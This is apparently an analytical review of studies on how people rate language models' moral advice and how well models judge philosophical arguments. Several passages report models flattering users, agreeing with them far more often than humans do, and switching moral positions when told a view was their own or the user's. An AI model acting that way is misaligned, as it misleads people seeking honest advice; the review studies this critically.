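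Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that readers favour humans as members of their own group. But they didn't tell participants who had written each justification, so "belief" means the participant's own guess. Someone who finds a justification cold might therefore guess that a machine wrote it, which would produce the same data. Garcia and colleagues also suggest that people may misattribute an answer because they are uncomfortable with having preferred a machine's, which would again mean that agreement affects the guess. In the personal dilemmas, the pattern was strong with the older model (d = 0.84) but nearly absent with the newer one (d = 0.11).

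Researchers have to assign the labels themselves to isolate the effect of what readers believe about the source. When Meincke and colleagues named the sources, the model's share of choices fell by about seven percentage points. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) showed 189 people in the UK advice that GPT-4o had written on six everyday dilemmas. They told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". The label affected people's opinion of the adviser but not their opinion of the advice.

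The label did not significantly affect how participants rated the quality of the advice or what they decided should be done. But they rated Shields as more reliable, at 57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale. When the advice was to act generously, they also rated him as more trustworthy.

The two experiments are easy to reconcile. Meincke's participants had to choose between two replies, so a label could tip a close decision, whereas Landes's participants saw one piece of advice at a time. Landes and colleagues could also have missed a small effect because they had only 189 participants.

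In both experiments, labeling an answer as machine-written either counted against it or made no difference. Hiding the source can therefore remove a disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why readers who don't know the source prefer the model's answer.

### Agreeing with the verdict

Landes and colleagues also varied what the advice recommended, and this mattered far more than the label. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Some participants read advice to keep the promise, and others read advice to take the extra money. GPT-4o wrote both versions, each in four sentences and in much the same polished tone.

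Across the six dilemmas, participants rated the quality of the generous advice 78.9 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice 39.2. If the groups were about equal in size, Cohen's d is about 1.6, twenty times GPT-4's lead over Appiah in 2023. That comparison is rough because the two experiments asked different questions, but what the advice recommended clearly had a very large effect on its rating.

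Some of that effect may come from the quality of the reasons. The selfish advice includes the claim that the uncle will probably see the sale as a smart financial move, which is hard to believe. A reader could rate the advice lower for this weak argument without caring much about the verdict. Still, the same model wrote both versions under similar instructions, so differences in authorship and fluency can't explain much of the gap.

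The verdict may also explain why readers preferred the machine answers in Garcia's personal dilemmas. In these dilemmas, text-davinci-003 approved of harming someone less often than the human participants did. Most people dislike the idea of pushing a man off a bridge, and half of the agreement score measured only whether readers agreed with the yes or no. A model that answers "no" more reliably than people do will therefore win agreement even if its justifications are no better. Garcia and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that readers facing a hard conflict value careful deliberation and the models' answers seemed more reasoned.

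The researchers' analysis of vocabulary roughly fits Appiah's explanation, though it shows only correlations. They trained a program to predict agreement from the words in each justification. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", which tend to appear in arguments for sacrificing someone, predicted disagreement. "Murder", which often appeared in statements that killing innocent people is always wrong, predicted agreement.

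### Is it the wording?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (November 2025), a reply to Aharoni's experiment, argues that GPT-4 seemed morally better than the students because of how it wrote. The reply appeared in *Scientific Reports*, which had also published the experiment.

One of the ten pairs, about a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs, shows why this is plausible. The student wrote that the man had hurt someone innocent, that his intentions were wrong from the beginning, and that he had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that threatening the victim violated "the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", and that spending the money on drugs would add to the harm.

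Both passages say that the robber harmed an innocent person and had a bad motive. GPT-4's sounds more like a textbook, and readers could easily have taken that for intelligence. But it also names the rights the robber violated, whereas the student's adds a detail about the victim that isn't in the scenario and wouldn't matter if it were. A philosopher might prefer GPT-4's passage for those reasons, so it isn't obvious how much of the difference is style.

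Aharoni and colleagues had already removed some differences in style by correcting the grammar in both sets of answers and deleting phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost every GPT-4 answer. Even with the length limit, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers acknowledge that readers may use style to judge content, and they recommend repeating the experiment with passages closer in length.

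Garcia and colleagues came closer to matching style. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite text-davinci-002's answers to look more human by shortening them, adding typing errors and imitating human examples. The rewritten answers matched the human ones in length and number of errors. A new group of 77 people found them harder to tell from the human ones, and in the personal dilemmas their accuracy fell below 60%, though still better than chance. Participants also no longer favoured the machine's answers in those dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgment.

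This is weaker evidence for the reply to Aharoni than it looks. Before the rewriting, text-davinci-002's lead in the personal dilemmas was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.31), so there was little preference to remove. The test that showed a significant change also included text-davinci-003's answers, which had a much clearer lead (d = 0.67) and which nobody had rewritten. Rewriting those would have been more informative.

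They also found, however, that length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected whether people thought a human had written an answer but didn't consistently predict whether they agreed with it. These are crude measures of style. Adding typing errors doesn't test the effect of a confident tone, an orderly structure or a phrase like "personal autonomy", any of which might matter more.

### Law professors judging law professors

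Experts also seem to prefer models' answers, at least in law, though one might expect them to be harder to impress with fluent prose alone. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions typical of a contracts course. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered them, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors then compared answers in pairs without knowing who had written them.

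The law professors preferred the model's answer in 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the model's answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers, according to the abstract reproduced in the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026).

Winning 75% of comparisons corresponds to a d of almost 1 by the formula in the previous section, far more than any model's lead over Appiah. Much of the difference may come from the choice of opponent. The 75% is an average over all the professors, and the models did only about as well as the best of them. Appiah is more like the best professor than the average one, since a newspaper chose him to write its column. If the Wharton researchers had compared GPT-4 with sixteen philosophers picked without regard to their writing, it might have won by a wider margin.

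Salinas and colleagues report that the professors' preferences were consistent with one another and reflected shared professional standards. A few eccentric judges are therefore less likely to explain the result, but style still could, because law professors may share a taste for well-organised prose as well as a view of what makes a legal answer correct. The harm flags are better evidence that content mattered, because a professor who flags an answer is presumably worried about what a student would learn from it.

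Julian Nyarko, a co-author of the study, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the researchers chose law because it requires judgment. Law is therefore a closer comparison for ethics than arithmetic would be. The study shows that specialists can prefer a model's answers to their colleagues' in a subject where many questions have no single right answer, so a preference for models doesn't always mean the evaluators lack expertise.

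That preference is harder to interpret when the question is moral. If a student asks whether a shop's advertisement counts as an offer, the answer is usually no, with some well-known exceptions, and a professor can check it against the cases. Much of first-year teaching consists of explaining such rules clearly. The man with the secret trust fund needed advice that took account of what he had told his spouse, not an explanation of what people generally think about honesty in marriage, and there is no case law to settle which considerations should win. Philosophers do share standards for arguments, but they could apply them all correctly and still disagree about what he should do.

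Ethics researchers could copy the design by having several moral philosophers each write questions, answer them and judge one another's answers alongside a model's. This would show whether the model was beating the average philosopher or the best one, and how far the judges agreed. Salinas and colleagues suggest using another language model as the judge to test more systems cheaply. In ethics this would be riskier, because the second model might share the first one's habits and there would be no settled doctrine to check its judgments against.

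### Flattery

Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that 11 language models agreed with their users 49% more often than humans did. This is a relative increase, so if people took the user's side in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. The figure compares the models with other people rather than with the right answer, so it doesn't show which of the extra agreements were mistakes.

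More than 2,400 people took part in the study's experiments, and they trusted the flattering advice more. This is better evidence about flattery than the comparisons with Appiah, because his replies differed from GPT-4's in many ways at once. If people trust an answer more when it takes their side, training a model on their ratings will tend to make it more flattering, even if no developer intends this.

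Flattery could have helped GPT-4 against Appiah. The Wharton researchers asked judges to imagine having sent the letter, and GPT-4 praised the man with the trust fund for moving towards honesty. Judges who imagined themselves in his place might have enjoyed the praise a little. But flattery can't explain Aharoni's result, because GPT-4's passages in that study explained why it is wrong to rob someone or shoot a dog, and weren't addressed to anyone with a problem.

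Flattery may also affect the person with the problem more than it affects a stranger. Landes's participants disliked the advice to sell the laptop for $300, but they didn't own it. The owner, who stood to gain $100, might have welcomed being told that the uncle would understand. If so, ratings from people who only imagine having the problem underestimate how much flattery appeals to those who have it.

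### Advice that changes minds

Advice can influence people even when they don't rate it highly, so researchers have also measured whether a model's advice changes what people think. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), an early study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, found that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and that readers' judgments moved towards whichever advice they saw. If the question has a right answer, the advice must have moved some readers away from it.

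*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites the experiment as evidence that ChatGPT might change how people think about moral questions without their noticing.

The version of ChatGPT in that experiment is long out of date, and Landes and colleagues point out two other limits. Participants read advice prepared in advance instead of talking to a model, and few people ever have to decide whether to sacrifice someone. So in their second study, they had 490 people give their view on an everyday dilemma and then ask their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant in the useless-advice group asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant.

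Participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Both groups then returned to the original dilemma, this time with advice that GPT-4o had written for the first study. Their answers shifted by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the chatbot's earlier advice had been useful made no detectable difference to the shift.

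The selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points and the generous advice by 15, although participants in the first study had rated the selfish advice much worse. Low ratings from readers therefore don't mean that advice is harmless. The selfish advice may have had the larger effect because most people started near the generous end of the scale and had more room to move the other way.

In a third study, the chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model one answer at a time, as long as each answer seems good enough.

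More charitably, participants who got a bare recommendation may have thought of the reasons themselves instead of simply deferring. "Keep your promise to your uncle" hardly needs an argument, because any reader can supply the reason. Researchers could test this with dilemmas in which the reasons for the right answer are hard to see. On either explanation, changing people's minds about everyday dilemmas doesn't show that a model argues well.

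### What experiments have isolated

Experiments that directly varied the label, the recommendation and the amount of flattery give good evidence that each can affect how people respond to moral advice. The evidence on wording is much less direct. Rewriting a model's answers makes them harder to identify, but it is unclear whether it makes people like them less. Two other explanations, that readers recognise GPT-4 by its superior answers and that they value its careful deliberation, are guesses made after the results were known.

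Whether readers are responding to better reasoning is the most important question for judging philosophical competence, and comparing two finished replies can't answer it. One way to find out would be to swap the prose. An editor could rewrite the points in Appiah's reply in GPT-4's manner and GPT-4's points in Appiah's, which gives two versions of each reply, or four texts to rate for each letter. These invented ratings show what the experiment might find:

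| | In Appiah's prose | In GPT-4's prose |
|---|---|---|
| Appiah's points | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4's points | 4.6 | 5.0 |

In this example, the two original replies tie at 5.0, much as they did at Wharton. But readers rate Appiah's points 0.4 higher than GPT-4's in either prose style, and they rate GPT-4's prose 0.4 higher than Appiah's with either set of points. The tie would then hide the fact that the philosopher had the better argument. In reality, readers could equally prefer GPT-4's points and Appiah's prose.

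The editor would find it hard to rewrite GPT-4's passage about the robbery in a student's words, because they would have to decide whether "personal autonomy" is a reason the student had missed or only a grander way of saying that the victim was innocent.

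## Scoring the reasoning instead of the impression

Another way to separate the reasons from the prose, without changing the text, is to have judges score the argument and the writing separately using a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. If "personal autonomy" adds nothing to the point that the victim was innocent, a judge can rate GPT-4's reason no better than the student's and still give GPT-4 full marks for clarity. This takes much longer than asking readers which passage they prefer. The judges also need a question they can agree on even when they disagree about the moral problem.

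### Rating an objection in its context

Cooper and colleagues rate arguments instead of conclusions. Their judges read a short defense of a position, then a critique of it, and score how much damage the critique does.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and online forums, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and one of them, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of these. Even a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. By comparison, the typical Prolific participant in the Wharton forced choice spent under three minutes on a letter and two full replies.

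The judges score each critique from 0 to 1 on these main criteria:

| Criterion | What the judge scores |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |

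Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose an author argues that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, that either would establish Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. Z is still 50% likely because of Y, so the critique removes a third of the author's confidence in Z, and its centrality is about 1/3.

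The judges score correctness separately because a critique can be entirely true but trivial, or can contain one fatal objection among several false remarks. They also score how much of the text is "dead weight", such as a complaint that the author ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" without naming any. Such a remark can sound thoughtful to a reader in a hurry. Appeals to authority add nothing to the strength score, so "most philosophers reject dualism" doesn't count as an objection to dualism.

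Finally, the judges give an overall score by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting for insight, clarity and errors. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. Style can therefore still affect the result, but much less than it might when a reader picks a favourite.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of the positions is that the gap between "is" and "ought" can be bridged, though many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish what people ought to do. The proposed counterexample uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse and has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like statements of fact, one about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other about how reliable her beliefs are.

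One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, so someone can accept it and still believe that Bertie should stay single, or that nobody has any moral duties.

Another critique is that the second premise contains the "ought". The premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true implies that whenever she thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a very strong moral claim. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

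Claude Opus 4, the Anthropic model that endorsed a bad objection after little reasoning, gave the first critique 0.9 overall. Like the experts, it rated the critique as clear and aimed at something central. But it scored the critique's strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1, while no expert went above 0.1 for strength or 0.2 for correctness. In its explanation, the model noted that the premise describes what someone believes, which is why the objection fails. It then asserted that the premise contains a hidden "ought" anyway, called this a well-known fallacy and described the critique as "devastating".

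The case also shows why separate criteria are useful. The bad objection is short, clear and aimed at the right target, so a reader could prefer it to the better one, which is harder to follow. Nobody could tell from that preference alone whether the reader had misjudged the logic or just liked a brisk answer.

### How far the experts agree

Scoring critiques would achieve little if experts disagreed about them as much as they do about free will. To check whether they did, four of the researchers independently rated 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two other people rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed.

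The vast majority of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the method's main idea, though the raters had worked together on the project and might share a view of what makes a good argument. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more.

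One of the three remaining disagreements was about whether poverty makes people less free. The position was that only interference by other people can do that. The critique was that it would be strange to call someone born without legs free to walk, but to call someone whose government removed their legs just after birth unfree. Cooper gave the critique 0.35, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique depends on readers finding the comparison compelling, and a rubric can't do much to change whether they do.

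### Counting wrongly ordered pairs

To test a model as a judge, the team had it give each critique an overall score. They then checked whether it had put critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper. A mistake about two critiques that she scored 0.43 and 0.45 hardly matters, so they weighted each mistake by the gap between her scores:

ranking error = (sum of the human gaps for wrongly ordered pairs) / (number of pairs)

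If the model gives two critiques the same score, half the gap counts. The team calculated this for each position and averaged the results.

Suppose Cooper scored three critiques 0, 0.35 and 0.95, and a model scored them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The model swapped the first two but ordered the other two pairs correctly. The error is the gap between Cooper's scores for the swapped pair, divided by the number of pairs, which is 0.35 / 3, or about 0.12. If the model had instead swapped the last two, the error would have been 0.60 / 3 = 0.20.

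A judge that guesses gets each pair wrong half the time, so its expected error is half the average gap. The random judge in the study scored 0.173, which implies an average gap of about 0.35. Dividing a model's error by the average gap gives the share of its decisions that were wrong, weighted by the size of the gap. The last column of this table is calculated this way and doesn't come from the study.

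| Judge | Ranking error | 95% interval | Weighted share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.064 to 0.096 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.073 to 0.107 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.082 to 0.116 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.122 to 0.170 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.158 | 0.134 to 0.182 | 46% |
| Random | 0.173 | 0.157 to 0.189 | 50% |

GPT-5 was the best of about forty models and clearly better than chance, but how good it was in absolute terms is less clear. The dataset's weak critiques are disproportionately machine-written, and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following the argument.

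The team also measured how close a judge's scores were to Cooper's across all the criteria. On 209 critiques that she and Caspar Oesterheld had both rated, his average error was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208, about 50% higher. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the best models are getting close to experts. Most models weren't close, and only a few leading ones had a lower squared error on the overall score alone than a judge who gives every critique the dataset's average of a little over 0.3.

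Extended "thinking" before an answer made little difference. Of ten models tested with and without it, thinking lowered the ranking error for six, raised it for three and left it unchanged for one. Claude Opus 4's error fell from 0.099 to 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers suspect that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Their basic prompt also told models to think step by step, so even the versions without extended thinking did some reasoning first.

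### The popular adviser as a judge of arguments

Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above Appiah's, but the model did only a little better than guessing when it judged philosophical critiques. Its interval overlaps with the random judge's, though this doesn't prove that it was guessing, since both judged the same critiques. The contrast between these results is the best sign so far that readers can like a model's advice even if the model is poor at telling a good objection from a bad one.

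It is only a sign, because giving advice is a different task from rating critiques. Many wise people would struggle to explain what is wrong with the argument about Aunt Dahlia. The version of GPT-4o that the team tested dates from August 2024, and Dillion and colleagues may have used a different one. The ranking error also measures agreement with Cooper, so any mistakes or quirks of hers count against the models. The team added some critiques because the best model judges disagreed about them, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been.

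The dataset went online in July 2026, but the manuscript is from September 2025 and covers no models from 2026. A later paper, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), used 747 of the human-written critiques to check whether further training had changed how Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B judge arguments. Its scores can't be added to the table because the original team hadn't released the prompt behind its results on the full set of criteria, and the researchers had to write their own. Most of Qwen's responses also hit the length limit mid-reasoning, so the researchers had to raise the limit fourfold and use a smaller sample. Scores on a test like this can depend on details such as the prompt and the length limit, as well as on philosophical skill.

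*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had models produce objections as well as judge them. For each of 20 concepts, one copy of a model repeatedly looked for counterexamples to a definition, and another copy repaired the definition. If someone defines a lie as a false statement, for example, an honest mistake is a counterexample, and the repair might be to add that the speaker must believe the statement is false. Human experts and a model judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the model judge accepted about twice as many as the experts did. More rounds made the definitions longer but not more accurate.

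The model judge's lenient scoring resembles Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia, since in both cases a model accepted objections that experts rejected. If this is common, it is a problem for any test that uses a model to grade philosophical work, as most of the large tests do.

### Marking answers against a checklist

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, too many for experts to read every answer from many models. Experts therefore wrote the marking criteria, and a language model applied them. The more than 23,000 criteria describe what a good response should include or avoid, such as identifying a relevant consideration, weighing a trade-off or recommending something practical. According to the data company Scale AI, 53 philosophy experts took part.

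The LessWrong post *Notes on MoReBench* explains that each criterion has a weight between −3 and 3. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the weighted decisions add up to a score. A stricter version of the score penalises long responses because they have more room to satisfy criteria. The judge model's decisions had an F1 score of about 76%, a measure that combines the share of its positive decisions that are correct with the share of the criteria actually met that it finds. The post calls the judge good but far from perfect, which seems fair.

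The researchers report on the benchmark's project page that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did. Models also favoured particular moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Cooper's team had found that better models generally judged arguments better. The two findings about ability can both be true, because covering the points on an expert's list is a different skill from recognising a bad objection and need not improve with general ability.

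Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, offer another explanation. Strong models meet only about 60% to 75% of the experts' criteria, and sceptics have read this as a weakness in the models' moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar argue that most of the shortfall comes from how the benchmark asks its questions and marks the responses. (Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, which they count among the sceptical papers.)

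The philosophers had written lists of criteria, while the models had written open-ended analyses. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, for 100 of the cases, then had the benchmark's judge model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each list.

| Model | Score for its open-ended response | Share of experts' points in its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
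| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their responses, so an omission doesn't show that a model was unable to identify the point. But a list naturally includes more considerations than an essay, whose author has to decide what matters most, and that decision is part of moral reasoning. The small models' results are also suspicious, since Llama 3.1 8B, which is tiny by current standards, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either nearly every language model can list the main considerations in a dilemma, or the judge model too readily matched items in a long list to the experts' points. Having philosophers check a sample of the judge model's decisions would help settle which.

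### Rewriting the experts' criteria

Zhu and Lazar also object to the criteria. MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would satisfy, but many of the criteria combine several demands or require a point to be made in a particular way. One, for instance, includes the phrase "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find overly specific criteria and propose more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. The two models changed 5,043 of 11,450 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and nearly all the increase came from the rewritten criteria.

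Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, and a response shouldn't lose marks because an expert broke the benchmark's own rules. But more general criteria are easier to meet, and sometimes a specific point separates good reasoning from a standard answer. In the case of the man with the secret trust fund, GPT-4's reply would meet the criterion "considers how the secret affects his spouse's trust" but fail "notices that he also lied about being a consultant". Replacing the second criterion with the first would raise the score by removing the test of whether the model read the letter carefully.

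It is hard to say how many of the rewrites did something like this. The reviewers GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the 13 models whose scores went up, so they weren't independent of the candidates. Philosophers could judge which of the old and new criteria a good answer should meet, without knowing which were which.

Zhu and Lazar also report that, across 11 models and 100 cases, the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' lists (5,748 against 2,542). They chose cases where the experts seemed to have the most to add, so the selection didn't favour the models. But 2,559 of the models' unique points fell under "practical wisdom or framing", a category that includes advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion and to present the dilemma evenly. This is good advice for almost any essay and has little to do with the particular dilemma. The experts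 had slightly more unique points about consequences, harm and benefit (917 to 878), while the models had more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 to 237). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' points may not count as moral considerations.

Perhaps their most useful criticism is that nobody asked philosophers to write the open-ended analyses, so nobody knows what a philosopher would score. If professionals got 65% on each other's criteria, a model's 70% would look much better.

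### From values to verdicts

A checklist can show that a response mentions honesty and privacy, but Zhu and Lazar concede that it is a poor test of whether the recommendation follows from them. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) test the reasoning that leads to the recommendation, to find out whether models could serve as artificial moral assistants, which help people think through a moral decision instead of making it for them. Such an assistant has to justify its conclusions, because a verdict alone doesn't help the user think the decision through.

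The researchers divide the reasoning into two steps. The model first works out what an abstract value requires in the situation, then checks whether a proposed action meets that requirement. In one scenario, a doctor named Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. Given the value of sanctity, the model might derive the rule that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and conclude that helping the patient die would break it. Another value could support a different rule and the opposite verdict.

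Galatolo and colleagues call the first step abductive. It assumes, for example, that someone is acting loyally, and looks for a rule of conduct that would explain why their behaviour counts as loyal. The second step is deductive because it applies a rule to a case.

GPT-4o and its smaller version wrote the scenarios and the sample arguments, including plausible arguments for wrong conclusions. Judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education marked these arguments. Then 18 open models marked the same arguments and wrote their own. A small model trained on the human marks scored the arguments these models wrote.

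The models were much better at applying a rule than at deriving one. Gemma 3 12B had 98% of its applications accepted but only 80% of its derivations, and Llama 3.3 70B had 90% and 47%. Of the 18 models, 17 did better at applying rules. If this holds up, models are weakest at the step that needs the most moral judgment, because working out what loyalty requires of someone is usually harder than checking whether they did it.

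On test examples, the automatic marker agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time on each step, so a score of 98% can't mean that 98% of the arguments were sound. When the models had to mark other people's arguments, the best of them matched the human judges on about 71% of the deductive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Galatolo and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Claude to promote open research. They also left out reasoning models, whose thinking they compare to a stream of consciousness. Their results therefore don't cover the systems that most people ask for advice.

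Google's Gemma 3 models appear in all three projects, which allows a rough comparison. In Zhu and Lazar's tests, the 4B version, one of the smallest, scored 69.7 on MoReBench's original criteria, almost level with GPT-5.4's 70.2. The larger 27B version came third among the moral assistants, but its ranking error on Cooper's dataset was 0.163, barely better than guessing. Cooper's test, in which experts scored every argument themselves, also separates strong models from weak ones most clearly. The three projects used different prompts and judges, so these numbers don't measure a single ability. Still, they suggest that language models can list considerations and apply rules fairly easily but have more trouble telling whether an objection works.

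### Stability

A good reasoner should also reach the same judgment when nothing relevant has changed, and models often don't. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, in part by attributing a position the model hadn't favoured to various sources. GPT-4o switched to that position 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's, although none of these labels is a reason to believe it. Newer models were much steadier, and GPT-5.4 switched in only 12% of cases when told that the position was its own. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two wrongs, such as a breach of loyalty and a breach of fairness, to test whether their choices fitted a consistent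 ranking. In such a ranking, if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking even loosely, and in 26 of 30 comparisons the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two options. Averaging all of a model's choices hid the problem, because four of the five models then seemed to have a tidy ranking with physical harm at the top. The researchers ran all five without extended reasoning and took each choice from the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so a model that deliberates first might be more consistent.

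## From good answers to philosophical competence

Joshua May, the philosopher at UAB who co-wrote the Haas paper, complains that recent studies of moral advice have led many researchers to credit language models with moral expertise. As he told UAB, that takes more than plausible-sounding advice. Researchers seldom spell out how they get from one to the other, but the reasoning seems to have four steps:

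1. Readers can't tell a model's answer from an expert's, or they prefer the model's.
2. So the model's answer is good.
3. So it comes from an ability that carries over to new questions.
4. So the model is philosophically competent.

The evidence supports a weak form of the opening claim. Experts on Dennett picked out his answer about half the time on a hard test, and in the larger blind comparison readers chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 54% of the time. Each further step in the argument needs its own evidence. To infer from readers' preferences that the answers are good, researchers have to show that readers can recognise a good answer. To infer an ability from good answers, they have to test the model on questions that its training can't have prepared it for. And that ability amounts to philosophical competence only if the model can also meet objections and give up arguments that fail.

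The model may be philosophically competent even if readers are poor judges of competence, but in that case their ratings aren't a reason to believe that it is.

### What a moral expert would be

In his 1972 paper "Moral Experts", Peter Singer argued against the view, common among philosophers of the time, that their training gave them no special insight into what people ought to do. He argued that working out what to do takes information, clear concepts and sound argument, so someone who is familiar with moral arguments and has time to think should reach well-founded conclusions more often than someone who lacks both. This account doesn't exclude machines. Language models have plenty of information, so on Singer's view the main question is whether they argue soundly.

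Cholbi sets a higher standard, arguing that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and use it to support their advice. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, the expert has to be a utilitarian. An adviser who draws on different theories in different cases wouldn't qualify, even if their advice were sensible. Since philosophers don't agree on a theory, they couldn't agree on which advisers, human or machine, meet this standard.

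In 2009, Alison Hills distinguished holding a correct moral belief from understanding why it is correct. In one of her examples, Eleanor wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat, asks a reliable friend, and believes the friend, who says it is. If the friend is right, Eleanor's belief is correct, but she may not know why, or whether the same reason applies to eggs. For Hills, someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and can do the same in similar cases.

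Researchers can test most of these abilities. The advice experiments tested only whether a model could write an explanation that readers liked, the ability that general training on human text would most easily produce. Handling a similar case is a better test because the model has to notice what has changed and judge whether it matters.

### Whether readers can recognise one

*Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* lists several reasons for doubting that people can rely on moral experts. There may be nothing to know about morality, nobody may be better placed than anyone else to know it, or there may be experts whom ordinary people can't identify. Cholbi calls a version of this last difficulty the credentials problem. People can check an expert's moral advice only if they can already tell whether it is correct, in which case they don't need the expert. Weather forecasters don't have this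 problem, because anyone can compare their forecasts with the weather.

The credentials problem applies to the ratings of model advice. If a reader comparing two replies to the man with the secret trust fund already has a firm view about what he should tell his spouse, her rating will mostly reflect how far each reply agrees with her. If she has no view, she has to rely on signs of expertise such as confident prose, which models are very good at producing. Either way, a high rating gives little independent evidence that the advice is correct.

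Readers who don't know what the man should do can still see that a reply overlooks his lie about being a consultant, at least once someone points it out. Researchers could therefore ask readers to rate each reply again after reading an expert's short criticism of it. Ratings that didn't fall after the criticism would be better evidence of quality than first impressions. The judges in Cooper's dataset avoid the problem differently, by scoring arguments instead of verdicts.

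Some philosophers have suggested also checking what happens to people after they follow the advice. For example, researchers could recruit people with real dilemmas, give half of them a model's advice and half a columnist's, and interview them six months later. This would measure more than a first impression, but the results would still need moral interpretation, because a man who confesses might lose his marriage and still have been right to confess.

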